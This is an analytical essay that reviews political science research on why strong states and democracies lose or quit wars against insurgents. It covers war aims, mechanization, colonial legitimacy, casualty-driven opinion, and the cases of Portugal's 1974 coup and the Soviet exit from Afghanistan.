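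Sullivan studied all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. She placed each war aim on a scale from brute force to coercion, and recorded whether the opponent was a state or a guerrilla group and whether each side had allies. According to the University of Georgia, her model identified the correct outcome in 80% of the conflicts. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan in the 1980s and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War.

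According to the Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a second article, from 2008, describes the difference between the two kinds of aim.

| Aim | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

Predicting success for every brute-force aim and failure for every other aim would therefore have been right 75% of the time for the first kind and more than half the time for the second. The full model does better, but by less than the 80% figure might suggest.

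Sullivan attributes the difference to uncertainty. A strong state can estimate the losses it will take to seize something by comparing the two armies. The losses it will take to make a target comply are much harder to predict, because they depend on how much the target will endure. Suppose a power is willing to accept losses of up to 100. If it can tell that taking a province will mean losses of between 40 and 80, it can start the war confident that it will finish. If making people obey could mean losses of anything from 20 to 300, and its best guess is 70, it will start that war too, but will often reach 100 without succeeding. It can fail this way even if it is as resolved in the second war as in the first.

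This explanation fits wars that a strong power seemed to have won but later lost. The United States could drive the Taliban from power by force in 2001, but it could not keep an allied government in place without Afghans' cooperation. The first aim could succeed and the second fail without any change in American voters or basic interests. It also helps explain why irregular wars are so hard for occupiers, since governing a population nearly always requires some compliance from it.

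Unlike resolve, war aims are often observable before a war ends, because governments announce them. But governments also announce several at once and change them later, and a researcher who knows that an intervention failed may be tempted to treat its most ambitious aim as the real one. Mack's theory is still needed, because how long each side will endure the war matters even when the aim is compliance. Sullivan agreed that poor strategy and weak resolve play a part, and her work is most useful for identifying the wars they are likely to decide.

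### Machines and the identification problem

Even a determined occupier has to tell insurgents from civilians, which is difficult because insurgents live among civilians and look like them. This is called the identification problem. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson argue that armies became worse at solving it when they adopted vehicles and aircraft after the First World War.

Nineteenth-century armies got much of their food and fodder from the places where they fought, so their soldiers had to deal with local people every day. The soldiers were often brutal, but they learned who was who. A mechanized army depends on fuel and spare parts from far away. Its soldiers live in bases and travel through villages in vehicles, so they learn less about the people there and are less able to reward those who cooperate and punish only those who help the insurgents.

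An invented example shows how much information matters. Suppose 1,000 insurgents live among 99,000 civilians. An army that knows the area well arrests 80% of the insurgents and mistakenly arrests 1% of the civilians, so it holds 800 insurgents and 990 civilians. A less informed army arrests 60% of the insurgents and 5% of the civilians, so it holds 600 insurgents and 4,950 civilians. About nine in ten of its prisoners are innocent. It leaves twice as many insurgents free as the first army and gives five times as many civilian families a grievance. A bigger army with the same error rates would not solve this problem.

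Lyall and Wilson tested the argument on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. The more mechanized an army was, the more likely it was to lose. States were also more likely to lose if they were occupiers or if the insurgents had outside support, but rough terrain did not help the insurgents. Helicopters carry soldiers over the people they might otherwise have met. In a simple comparison, states that used 25 or more helicopters won 4 of their 32 wars (12.5%), while other states won 41 of 103 (40%).

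The gap is about 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But states don't receive helicopters at random. A government may send more because a war is going badly, and the countries that own the most are also the most likely to fight far from home. The same few countries account for several of the 32 wars, so the evidence is weaker than 32 independent cases would provide. The statistical models adjust for some of these differences, but not for how difficult a government already knew the war to be.

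Lyall and Wilson also compared two US Army divisions that served in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne, which had far fewer vehicles per soldier. The comparison is useful because both belonged to the same army and fought in the same war, but they served in different regions. The 4th Infantry Division's region included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home area, where it would probably have faced more hostility regardless of how its soldiers travelled.

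### The regime result since 1945

Lyall and Wilson also included regime type in their models. It was not statistically significant for 1800–2005 or 1918–2005. For 1945–2005, more democratic states were less likely to win, a statistically significant difference. When they instead used an indicator for stable democracies, it was not significant even for 1945–2005.

This gives some support to Merom, whose theory is about modern democracies and so applies best to the years after 1945. But if voters and a free press were the reason, the handicap should be clearest in stable democracies, where they have the most influence, and it is no longer reliable there. The handicap may come from some other difference along the scale, such as that between autocracies and mixed regimes. Or the indicator may miss a real effect because it treats all states below the threshold as the same.

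Lyall's later study, which used matching, found no relationship between democracy and defeat. It covered the whole period from 1800, so the two results don't contradict each other. A democratic handicap that appeared only after 1945 could be real, or it could arise because rich countries became more democratic and also more different from poor ones in ways the models did not measure.

### Whether mechanization is really the cause

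Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used new data on mechanization for 1989–2016 and found no relationship between how mechanized government forces were and how many civilians they killed. If mechanized armies could not tell insurgents from civilians, they would be expected to kill more civilians by mistake. Rebels did kill more civilians in wars against mechanized forces.

Mehrl concludes that machines make an army better at fighting but worse at gathering information. These effects could cancel out in the number of civilians the army kills. The rebel killings fit this interpretation if rebels who are losing battles turn on civilians instead, or if a poorly informed army fails to protect the people who help it. The study only partly rebuts Lyall and Wilson. It suggests that mechanization does not make armies deadlier to civilians overall, but Lyall and Wilson argued that it makes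 armies worse at choosing whom to punish. Two armies could kill equal numbers of civilians, one mostly by killing people who had helped the insurgents and the other almost at random. Mehrl also did not test whether mechanization affects who wins.

Machines may also help an occupier. *Excessive force or armored restraint?*, a 2021 talk at the University of Michigan, proposed that disciplined soldiers in armoured vehicles can more safely hold their fire because they are better protected than soldiers on foot. A frightened soldier on patrol may have to decide in a second whether an approaching car is dangerous, while a crew behind armour can wait. This would help to explain Mehrl's null result if better protection offsets poorer information.

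American and British units with different mixes of vehicles and infantry replaced one another in Iraq on a fixed rotation. Researchers can therefore compare what happened in the same place before and after a different kind of unit arrived, which is a better test than comparing divisions in different regions. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, by one of the researchers who used these rotations, concludes that the effects of an army's structure can't be judged apart from how it uses its forces. An army with many vehicles can still send its soldiers out on foot, so if they stay inside, their orders may be more to blame than the vehicles.

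That weakens the claim that machines themselves cause defeat, though perhaps not by much in practice. Vehicles need mechanics, drivers and guards, and an army that has spent its money on them has fewer soldiers to patrol villages on foot. The evidence from Iraq also covers only one occupation by two countries, while Lyall and Wilson were explaining a change over two centuries.

### The end of colonial rule

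MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that this decline has colonial origins. He disputes explanations based on the structure and doctrine of armies or on the weapons and motivation of insurgents. His main finding, according to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, is that incumbents were significantly more likely to lose colonial insurgencies after 1918.

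In the nineteenth century, colonial powers recognised one another's empires in treaties, and international law treated colonial rule as legitimate. Colonial rule lost that legitimacy in the twentieth century. A colonial power fighting a rebellion in 1955 therefore faced a world that no longer accepted its aim, even if its army was much better than the one that had conquered the colony. American pressure made the Netherlands leave Indonesia, for example, although Dutch forces had not been driven out.

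Mechanization and the decline of colonial legitimacy both date from about the time of the First World War, so the fall in win rates after 1918 does not show which mattered more. Lyall and Wilson control for whether a state was an occupier, but that variable has the same value for a British colony in 1850 and one in 1950, and MacDonald's argument is about what changed between those dates. Some of the effect they attribute to machines could therefore be due to the decline of colonial legitimacy.

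The colonial explanation also leaves out the American defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, where neither power was trying to keep a colony. Both were supporting governments that claimed to be independent. MacDonald's argument could cover these cases if hostility to colonial rule grew into hostility to foreign control in general, but then it would be much harder to distinguish from an explanation based on nationalism. It works best for places like Kenya, which Britain left even though it had suppressed the rebellion.

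### What the occupier effect means

In Lyall and Wilson's models for 1918–2005, occupiers had an estimated 59% lower chance of victory. This reduction is relative, so if a government fighting at home had a 40% chance of winning, a similar occupier would have about a 16% chance. The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the study's confidence intervals for percentage changes cannot be read literally, because they extend below -100% and a chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100%. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, and Zhukov also found that states fighting in a foreign country or colony did much worse.

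This finding fits Mack's theory, since an occupier can go home, but it doesn't prove it. The variable records only whether the counterinsurgent was foreign, and foreign armies differ from local ones in several other ways. Many of their soldiers don't speak the language, so they find it harder to identify insurgents. Their presence may also unite people who would otherwise have tolerated a bad government of their own. A single estimate combines all of these effects, so we can't tell from it how large each one is.

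The apparent disadvantage of outside powers may also partly reflect a selection effect. They often intervene because a friendly government is already losing, as the United States did in South Vietnam in 1965. If they take over the hardest wars, they will lose more often than home governments even if being foreign makes no difference.

Researchers would need to compare occupiers to separate these explanations. If Mack is right, occupiers with more at stake should do better, as the Soviet Union and China did in the territories they annexed. If information is the main problem, occupiers that know a country well should do better, but France lost Indochina and Algeria after ruling both for generations. Algeria is also hard to explain on Mack's account, because France had so much at stake there. Nationalism explains the French defeats more easily, but national feeling was also strong in the Baltic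 states and Tibet, where the insurgents lost.

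## Whether losses turn publics against a war and make democracies quit sooner

Democracies lose to insurgents about as often as autocracies do, as far as the statistics can show. They might still give up sooner, or after fewer deaths. Casualties would have that effect only if soldiers' deaths turned the public against the war and public opposition then made leaders withdraw. Most of the evidence on both steps comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked about every large war since the 1940s.

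### How support falls as casualties rise

In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), Mueller compared American polls about the Korean and Vietnam wars with the total number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the time of each poll. Support fell with the logarithm of casualties, dropping by about 15 percentage points each time the total rose tenfold.

Suppose that 70% of people support a war when it has caused 100 casualties. The rule then gives these figures:

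| Total casualties | Support | Points lost per 1,000 casualties since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | |
| 1,000 | 55% | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 0.17 |

Early casualties do far more political damage than later ones. Public support falls 15 points as casualties rise from 100 to 1,000, and just under 16 points over the next 10,000 casualties. The same pattern holds for deaths alone if they are a steady share of all casualties.

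Mueller's *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005) explains that people who backed a war reluctantly stop supporting it early, while those who remain are harder to discourage. (The Cato Institute expected Russian support for the war in Ukraine to decline in the same way.) So each further death does little political harm to a government that has already lost thousands of soldiers, which may be one reason leaders continue unpopular wars.

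The same number of deaths can reduce public support much more in one war than in another. By early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq, over half the public thought the war was a mistake. Opinion on Vietnam reached that point around the Tet Offensive, after nearly 20,000 deaths. By Mueller's rule, a difference that large corresponds to about 17 points of support. He attributes the gap to lower stakes in Iraq, because the weapons of mass destruction that had justified the invasion did not seem to exist. This is better evidence for Mack's theory than most, since Mueller did not have to infer the stakes from how the war ended.

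In the Second World War, Americans thought the stakes were very high. Early in 1944, after losses far greater than those in Iraq, only 14% expected that they would later consider joining the war a mistake. Even then, about 20% would have accepted a peace that left Hitler the territory he held.

Deaths on the other side seem to matter much less. In a 1988 poll, 86% of Americans said the number of American lives at risk should be very important in deciding whether to fight, and 79% said the same about civilians in the combat area. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, thinks only the answer about American lives describes how people behave, because Iraqi civilian deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and under the sanctions that followed caused little protest. This fits poorly with Merom's theory, although the theory requires only an educated minority to object. The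 pattern may not hold everywhere. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, cite a British study in which Iraqi civilian deaths reduced support for Tony Blair.

### Whether casualties or events move opinion

A running total of casualties can only go up, so it will correlate with anything that changes steadily during a war. It also doesn't distinguish a war that has killed 20,000 soldiers and is still killing 1,000 a month from one that has killed 20,000 but in which the killing has almost stopped. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalysed Mueller's data and argued that recent losses, as well as the total, affect public opinion.

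Sidman and Norpoth put the casualty effect to a stricter test. Pollsters had asked the standard question, whether the war was a mistake, in barely half the months of the Korean War and a third of the months of the Vietnam War. Sidman and Norpoth filled some gaps with similar questions and used a statistical method that handles the remaining gaps. They also adjusted for the fact that opinion tends to persist from month to month, and for turning points such as China's entry into the Korean War and the Tet Offensive. The figures below are the estimated changes in support when the number of Americans killed rises tenfold.

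| War | Deaths alone | After adjustment | Margin of error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | −20.5 points | +1.6 points | −27 to +30 |
| Vietnam | −9.6 points | −3.6 points | −7 to 0 |

They conclude that casualties had little effect, if any. For Korea, however, the margin of error is so wide that Mueller's 15-point effect fits the data as well as no effect. The Vietnam estimate makes a 15-point effect very unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

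Korea provides a good example of a turning point. Support fell from 63% in September 1950 to 39% in December, after China had entered the war. Based on casualties alone, the predicted fall was from 52% to 47%. But China's entry also brought heavy losses and gave Americans reason to expect many more. Because people can turn against a war over deaths they expect as well as those that have happened, adjusting for China's entry may remove part of the effect of casualties.

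### Whether people accept deaths if they expect to win

Sidman and Norpoth think support collapsed in both wars because people stopped expecting victory. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler reached a similar conclusion about Iraq. They divided the war into the invasion, the occupation, and the period after the United States handed formal sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. American deaths reduced President George W. Bush's approval during the occupation, but not during the invasion or after the handover. They think the public tolerates deaths when it sees progress.

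Louis Klarevas objected in *Casualties and Polls* that the division into phases was artificial. The dates correspond to real events, but a researcher who already knows how approval moved could choose other plausible dates and get a different result.

Gelpi and colleagues also used surveys from the 2004 election, which avoid this problem. Whether voters expected the war to succeed best predicted how many deaths they would tolerate, while whether they thought the war was right best predicted how they voted. A voter could therefore think the invasion was wrong, accept more deaths to finish it, and still vote against Bush.

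A survey taken at one moment cannot establish which belief came first. Someone who supports the war because they like the president may then tell the interviewer that it will succeed. The number of deaths people say they would accept is also an unreliable measure of their tolerance. Mueller mocks an earlier calculation by Feaver and Gelpi that Americans would on average accept 6,861 military deaths to bring democracy to Congo. A few very high answers can produce an average like that. If 93 out of 100 respondents say zero and seven say 100,000, the average is 7,000.

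Mueller's main reply is that Americans do not seem to mind defeat very much. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 Americans in 1983, and he easily won re-election the following year. In 1976, a year after South Vietnam collapsed, Gerald Ford campaigned on the fact that no Americans were fighting in Vietnam. Mueller also doubted that good news from Iraq would win back people who had turned against the war. He compared them to someone who pays twice what a car is worth and still regrets the purchase after coming to like the car.

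Violence in Iraq fell sharply after the United States sent more troops in 2007. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought the military effort was going well rose from about 30% to nearly half within a year, but the share who thought the invasion had been the right decision stayed at about 40%. Mueller was right that success would not change many people's minds about the decision to invade. Gelpi and colleagues could still be right about how many further deaths people would accept, which is what matters for how long a government can keep fighting.

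### Whether people follow events or politicians

Both sides of this dispute assume that people follow a war closely enough to react to it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky doubts this in *In Time of War* (2009). He argues that most people take their cues from politicians they trust, so the public supports a war while the leaders of both parties do and splits along party lines when those leaders disagree. Direct attacks such as Pearl Harbor and September 11 moved opinion, but otherwise American support for wars mostly followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict."

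In a 2004 experiment, Berinsky told some respondents how many Americans had died in Iraq. They supported the war about as much as those who weren't told. This is only weak evidence against the casualty theory, because Mueller's rule also predicts a small effect. Under that rule, someone who guessed 600 deaths and learned that the true number was 900 should become less than three percentage points more likely to turn against the war, a difference that a survey could easily miss.

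Iraq partly supports Berinsky's theory. By 2005 the gap between Republicans and Democrats in support for the war was larger than for any American military action in the previous half-century. But the theory less easily explains why so many Democrats opposed the war before it began, when leading Democrats had said little against it. Hayes and Guardino, in a paper discussed by Good Authority, suggest that these Democrats listened to foreign leaders, whose objections American news organisations widely reported. That may be true, but the theory could then explain opposition to almost any war, since somebody prominent nearly always objects.

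Independents are also hard to explain by politicians' cues. They had no party leader to follow, yet Mueller found that their support for the Iraq war moved much like that of Democrats. Sidman and Norpoth found that declining hopes of victory reduced support in both parties during the Korean and Vietnam wars. Politicians' cues seem to explain who turns against a war better than they explain why support falls at all. Politicians also read casualty reports, and they may turn against a war because of deaths their voters have barely noticed.

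### How long leaders fight on

Even a clear majority against a war does not end it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast* gives the month when more than half of Americans first called each of the Vietnam and Iraq wars a mistake. For Afghanistan, the closest equivalent is a *Washington Post*–ABC News poll from August 2009, in which 51% said the war was not worth fighting.

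| War | Majority turned against it | Last troops left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | August 1968 | March 1973 | 4 years 7 months |
| Iraq | June 2004 | December 2011 | 7 years 6 months |
| Afghanistan | August 2009 | August 2021 | 12 years |

These delays show that public opposition does not end a war immediately. Well over half of the American battle deaths in Vietnam came after Tet. Support reached its lowest point, 28%, in May 1971 (Eichenberg 2005, *Victory Has Many Friends*), and the last troops left almost two years later. Opposition did not even prevent escalation. Bush announced more than 20,000 additional troops for Iraq in January 2007, two months after his party had lost both houses of Congress, and Barack Obama sent another 30,000 to Afghanistan a few months after majority opinion had turned against that war.

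Politicians can find it hard to know what the public wants them to do about a war. People may think a war was a mistake without wanting to leave at once, and their answers can vary with the question. In August 2005 the *Washington Post* asked whether American forces should stay in Iraq until civil order returned, even if that meant more casualties, and 54% said yes. A Harris poll in the same month asked whether to keep "a large number" of troops there or bring most of them home within a year, and only 36% wanted to keep them.

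Mueller, in *Why this unpopular war has no tipping point*, adds that falling support cannot stop a president unless Congress acts on it. During the Vietnam War, Congress had an extra reason to hesitate, because North Vietnam held about 500 American prisoners and no politician could propose leaving without them. In a review of the effects of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Maxey (2025) argues that the public's early deference to presidents allowed institutional changes that were hard to reverse later. Maxey sees leaders who misuse or bypass public consent, rather than public opinion itself, as the main problem for American democracy.

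Opinion had a clearer effect on how these wars continued. Richard Nixon began withdrawing troops from Vietnam in 1969 and left more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese, so fewer Americans died each year. After Afghan forces took over most of the combat in Afghanistan at the end of 2014, American deaths there fell below 30 a year. Mueller had concluded in 2000 that American troops could stay abroad almost indefinitely if nobody was killing them. That fits the length of the war in Afghanistan but doesn't explain its end, because the United States was losing far fewer soldiers when it left than it had been ten years earlier.

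Leaders have left much faster when they had little invested in a mission. After the bombing in Lebanon, the number of Americans who wanted to send more troops rose sharply in polls, but the rise faded within days. Reagan withdrew the Marines about four months after the attack. The public had never cared much about the mission, and he could end it without abandoning a large national commitment.

Governments also try to anticipate opposition. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush got his commanders to agree to a casualty ceiling, which Mueller translates into at most 2,000 battle deaths. Polls at the time suggested the public would tolerate 1,000 to 2,000. In survey data reported by History News Network, 78% of American officers, and nearly as many civilian leaders, agreed that the public would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. If leaders believe this, expected casualties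 can affect policy before any fighting begins. This creates another selection effect, because some wars that would have been costly never start.

### How democracies can quit at fewer deaths without losing more often

The American cases cannot show whether democracies are unusual. In *Casualties, regime type and the outcomes of wars of occupation* (2016), Wells compared democratic and autocratic occupiers by relating an occupier's casualties to its leaders' decision to withdraw. Wells found that democratic occupiers win about as often as autocratic ones but give up at lower casualty levels.

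It seems odd that a side could be less willing to accept deaths and yet lose no more often. But how long it lasts also depends on how quickly its soldiers die. Take two occupiers with invented figures:

| Occupier | Deaths per year | Deaths at which it quits | Years until it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Autocracy | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 |

The democracy and the autocracy both lose to insurgents who can hold out for five years and defeat those who would collapse after three. Their records are identical even though the autocracy accepts four times as many deaths. If both instead lost 1,000 soldiers a year, the democracy would leave after two years and the autocracy after eight, so the democracy would lose to many insurgents whom the autocracy would defeat.

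There is some evidence that democracies lose soldiers more slowly. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, studied wars between states from 1815 to 2001. Volunteer armies had far fewer casualties than conscript armies, and democracies with volunteer armies had especially few. They argue that a government has to pay volunteers the market rate and finds them expensive to replace, so it trains them better and takes fewer risks with them. But democracies accepted heavy losses when an autocracy attacked them and their survival was at stake.

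This support is only partial. Only 52 of the 286 armies in their data used volunteers, and France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam sent conscripts. Horowitz and colleagues also cite contrary work by Vasquez, which found that democracies with conscript armies had fewer casualties in military disputes, perhaps because conscription puts the sons of influential families at risk. Saving soldiers may also slow victory. If a cautious army needs six years to defeat insurgents whom a reckless one could defeat in three, the democracy in the example will lose more often even though both occupiers quit after four years.

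Wells's finding has another possible explanation. Both occupiers might quit after four years because they see no progress, regardless of deaths. The democracy would still leave after 2,000 deaths and the autocracy after 8,000, so the number of dead at withdrawal does not measure how many deaths a country would have tolerated.

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare wars in which democracies lost soldiers at different rates.

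| Deaths per year | Withdrawal if the limit is 2,000 deaths | Withdrawal if the limit is four years |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | After 8 years | After 4 years |
| 500 | After 4 years | After 4 years |
| 1,000 | After 2 years | After 4 years |

To test whether losses make democracies quit sooner, researchers would need the occupier's deaths in every year of every war, the number of troops it had deployed, and the date its leaders decided to leave, which can be years before the last soldier goes. They would have to include victories, because when a power wins after 1,500 deaths, we can't tell whether it would have quit at 2,000. It would also help to know who died. Many of the soldiers who died for France in Indochina came from its colonies or the Foreign Legion, and French voters may have cared less about them than about the conscripts in Algeria.

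Even with these data, high death rates could coincide with early withdrawals because strong insurgents cause both. The best cases to study would be those where deaths changed for reasons unrelated to the insurgents' strength. Better military medicine, for example, saves wounded soldiers without bringing victory closer. If it also made democracies stay longer, that would be good evidence that deaths cause them to withdraw.

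### Democracies in long wars

If voters gradually run out of patience, democracies should do worse as wars go on. *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (Bennett and Stam, 1998) found this pattern in wars between states from 1816 to 1990. Democracies were more likely than autocracies to win early on, but after about 18 months they became far more likely to quit. Nakao gives the record for the 33 wars between states that democracies fought from 1816 to 2007.

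| Length of war | Wars | Democracy won | Draw | Democracy lost | Became another kind of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 26 | 20 (77%) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 months or more | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only seven long wars, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Bennett and Stam's comparison with autocracies is stronger evidence, but it also leaves out insurgencies, most of which last far longer than 18 months.

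Nakao's model suggests why a democracy might quit a long war even if its voters never became more sensitive to deaths. A democracy starts a war believing that it is probably the stronger side, but it isn't certain. Each period of fighting ends in victory, defeat or no decision, and indecision is more likely if the democracy is really the weaker side. So each indecisive period makes it less confident. Suppose it is 80% sure of its strength at the outset, and the chance of an indecisive period is 50% if it is right and 75% if it is wrong. Its confidence then falls as follows:

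| Indecisive periods so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it is the stronger side | 80% | 73% | 64% | 54% | 44% | 35% |

If the war is worth its losses only while confidence in winning is above 50%, the democracy quits after the fourth indecisive period. Losses are the same in every period, so it quits because the prospect of winning has fallen, as Gelpi and colleagues would expect. Meanwhile, the opponent has more reason to hold on because it can see that the democracy is getting closer to giving up.

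Nakao then adds voters who punish a leader for abandoning the war's original aims. They value those aims most at the start, when they are optimistic, so they punish giving up most severely early in the war and less as support declines. Leaders may therefore continue after the odds have turned against them, which could help explain the long delays in quitting Vietnam and Iraq. But the basic calculation does not involve elections, so an autocrat who started a war with the same hopes and learned the same things from the fighting would lose confidence just as quickly.

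In wars over their own territory, democracies do not seem to quit early. In Shale Horowitz's data they fought longer than autocracies, though Lyall found no difference across counterinsurgency wars in general. Horowitz also tested whether democracies' lower tolerance of costs led them to make peace sooner, and found less support for this than for the other main explanations. Autocracies did not always rely on force. Mao's China ended its first war with the Tibetans by promising them autonomy and its second by military victory.

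Horowitz suggests that voters tolerate these wars partly because most of the destruction and civilian deaths occur where the rebel group lives, while most voters live elsewhere. Rebels won only two of the 51 wars, so democracies' longer wars rarely ended in defeat. Horowitz left out colonial wars, in which casualties would be most likely to make a democracy leave.

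## What restrains autocracies that fight insurgents

Voters cannot remove an autocrat, but army commanders and party leaders can. An autocrat who fights insurgents also needs conscripts to report for duty and officers to obey orders. Portugal's dictatorship, for example, fought insurgents in Africa for thirteen years, until its own officers overthrew it in April 1974 and ended the wars.

### Portugal's shortage of soldiers

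António de Salazar ruled Portugal from the early 1930s until Marcello Caetano succeeded him in 1968. Their government faced insurgencies in Angola from 1961, Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and Mozambique from 1964. Portugal held elections, but nobody could use them to oppose the wars. According to Bender, in *Causes and Initial Implications of the Military Coup*, Caetano banned any debate about the colonies before the October 1973 election, arguing that voters had already endorsed his policy in 1969. Ferreira recounts in *The Destabilising Impacts of the Portuguese Colonial War* that censors removed pictures of dead bodies, criticism of Portuguese soldiers and any mention of negotiations.

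Portugal's government struggled to find soldiers for its three colonial wars, even though censorship and unfree elections limited public pressure on it. *African Troops in the Portuguese Colonial Army, 1961-1974* (Borges Coelho, 2002) gives the army's own figures for the three wars combined.

| Year | Troops from Portugal | Troops recruited in the colonies | Total | Share recruited in the colonies |
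|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 40,422 | 9,000 | 49,422 | 18% |
| 1967 | 84,636 | 29,155 | 113,791 | 26% |
| 1973 | 87,274 | 61,816 | 149,090 | 41% |

Many young Portuguese men, unable to vote against the colonial wars, avoided fighting in them. From 1967 to 1973 the number of troops from Portugal rose by only 3%, while the number of colonial recruits more than doubled. Over the whole war, what Borges Coelho calls the desertion rate, which probably includes a good deal of draft evasion, rose from 11.6% to 20.9%. Bender estimates that about 100,000 young men left the country to avoid military service.

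The army also worried about how people at home would react to deaths. Borges Coelho reports that irregular African units appealed to the army partly because they were cheap and partly because their casualties were "less repercussion-rich" than those of soldiers from Portugal.

According to figures Ferreira takes from the historian John Cann, 8,290 soldiers died on the Portuguese side and 27,919 were injured. The 5,797 dead from Portugal itself were about 0.07% of its population. That is more than twice the American share in Vietnam, but well short of the fivefold difference Engelhardt reported.

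Estimates of what the colonial wars cost Portugal vary because they count different things. Ferraz (2021), in *The Financial Costs of the Portuguese Colonial War, 1961-1974*, finds that the spending most directly related to the wars averaged 22% of state expenditure, or 3.1% of GDP, and estimates the total cost at 21.8 to 29.8 billion euros in recent prices. The more familiar figure of about half the state budget seems to cover all military spending in the early 1970s.

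Portugal was poor and the wars were expensive, but it could probably have paid for them a while longer. Its economy grew by more than 6% a year between 1950 and 1973, which contradicts Bender's claim that the wars caused economic stagnation. Ferraz even finds that higher war spending went with faster growth.

### From a dispute over promotion to a coup

The army lacked officers more than it lacked money. The military academy had 146 graduates in 1967 and only 40 in 1973. The regular officers who remained had to keep returning to Africa, and some were facing a fifth two-year tour, according to a June 1974 article in The New York Review of Books.

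In July 1973 the government tried to fill the gap by letting university graduates who had served as conscript officers stay on as career officers. This angered the regular officers, who had all been required to go through the academy. Around the same time, about 1,300 captains and majors petitioned the government over pay and conditions. Fewer than 200 officers met that October to discuss these grievances. By Bender's account, they soon realised that the state of the country worried them more. They broadly agreed that the wars should end through negotiation, and some talked of overthrowing the government.

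Portuguese officers published a manifesto in January 1974 stating that the colonial wars had no military solution. In February General António de Spínola, the deputy chief of staff and former commander in Guinea-Bissau, made much the same argument in a book that sold over 200,000 copies in a month. Caetano dismissed him in March. Ferreira says that the officers' movement formed partly in response to the book, but the officers had been meeting for months before it appeared, so it more likely gave an existing movement a famous ally.

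The officers took Lisbon on 25 April in less than a day. About 80% of the army was in Africa, and only about 8,000 combat troops were in Portugal. The Republican Guard and the paramilitary police could have resisted, according to The New York Review of Books, but nobody ordered them to. Caetano went to the Guard's headquarters and handed power to Spínola there.

The insurgents had not defeated the Portuguese army. The army had contained the insurgency in Angola, but it was losing ground in Mozambique, and insurgents in Guinea-Bissau had begun to shoot down its aircraft. Officers had studied the wars in Algeria and Vietnam in training, and concluded that Portugal could hardly succeed where France and the United States had failed. They staged the coup partly because of the burden of the wars and partly because they judged that more fighting would not win them.

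### What the coup did to Mack's argument

Mack finished his article before the coup in Portugal and added a discussion of it afterwards. Until then Portugal had been an awkward case for him, because a weak dictatorship was still fighting after more powerful democracies had given up. The coup made Portugal evidence for his view that regime type is secondary.

Events only partly matched his description. The ruling elite was in dispute, as he expected in an autocracy. The colonies took about 30% of Portuguese exports in 1959 but only 15% in 1973, while western Europe's share rose from 40% to 61%. Bender argues that the largest companies therefore lost interest in the wars, and one of them owned the firm that published Spínola's book. But the captains and majors who ended the wars were not part of that elite.

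The coup also suggests that the people who can remove an autocrat may act later and more drastically than voters do. Portugal fought in Africa for longer than France did in either Indochina or Algeria. Voters who are tired of a war can replace the government without changing the constitution, but Caetano had closed off the milder ways of changing his policy, and the coup ended the whole regime. This is only one case, and Portugal had other troubles in 1974, including the highest inflation in Europe.

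### The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan

The Soviet Union left Afghanistan without a coup or a mass protest. Its troops invaded in December 1979, and about 15,000 of them died over the next nine years. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In November 1986 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the war should end within a year or two, and the last troops left in February 1989.

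Soviet leaders fought a limited war in Afghanistan, even though they ran a dictatorship that could conscript as many men as it liked and censor news of their deaths. RAND cites the strategist Jeffrey Record, who notes that Soviet forces peaked at 90,000–120,000 in a country five times the size of Vietnam, where the United States had more than 500,000. The Soviet peak was only about 2% of the Soviet armed forces.

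Soviet deaths in Afghanistan peaked in 1984, before Gorbachev took power, so deaths alone do not explain when the Soviet Union left. Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy and improve relations with the West, and the war made both harder. This is close to Mack's account of a war competing with a government's other aims. As a new leader, he also had less reason than his predecessors to defend the original decision. But the insurgents were receiving more and better American weapons by 1986, so he may instead have concluded that the army could not win. In either case, voters did not force the withdrawal, and the Soviet war was shorter than the American one in Afghanistan.

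### How autocracies win

Autocracies defeat insurgents more often than these two cases suggest. Byman (2016) reports in *Death Solves All Problems*, using RAND data, that autocracies won 16 of 40 wars outright, lost 12, and had mixed results in most of the rest. He describes this record as almost as good as that of democracies.

If all 40 are among the 73 finished wars in RAND's study, other governments won 12 of the remaining 33, or 36%, slightly below the autocracies' 40%. Democracies may still have done better, because the 33 include what RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010) calls pseudo-democracies, which seldom succeed against insurgents. Byman adds that the autocracies' record may understate their ability, since many of their losses were to rebels with foreign support. But democracies have also lost to such rebels, as in Vietnam, so these losses don't show that autocracies are more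 capable than their record suggests.

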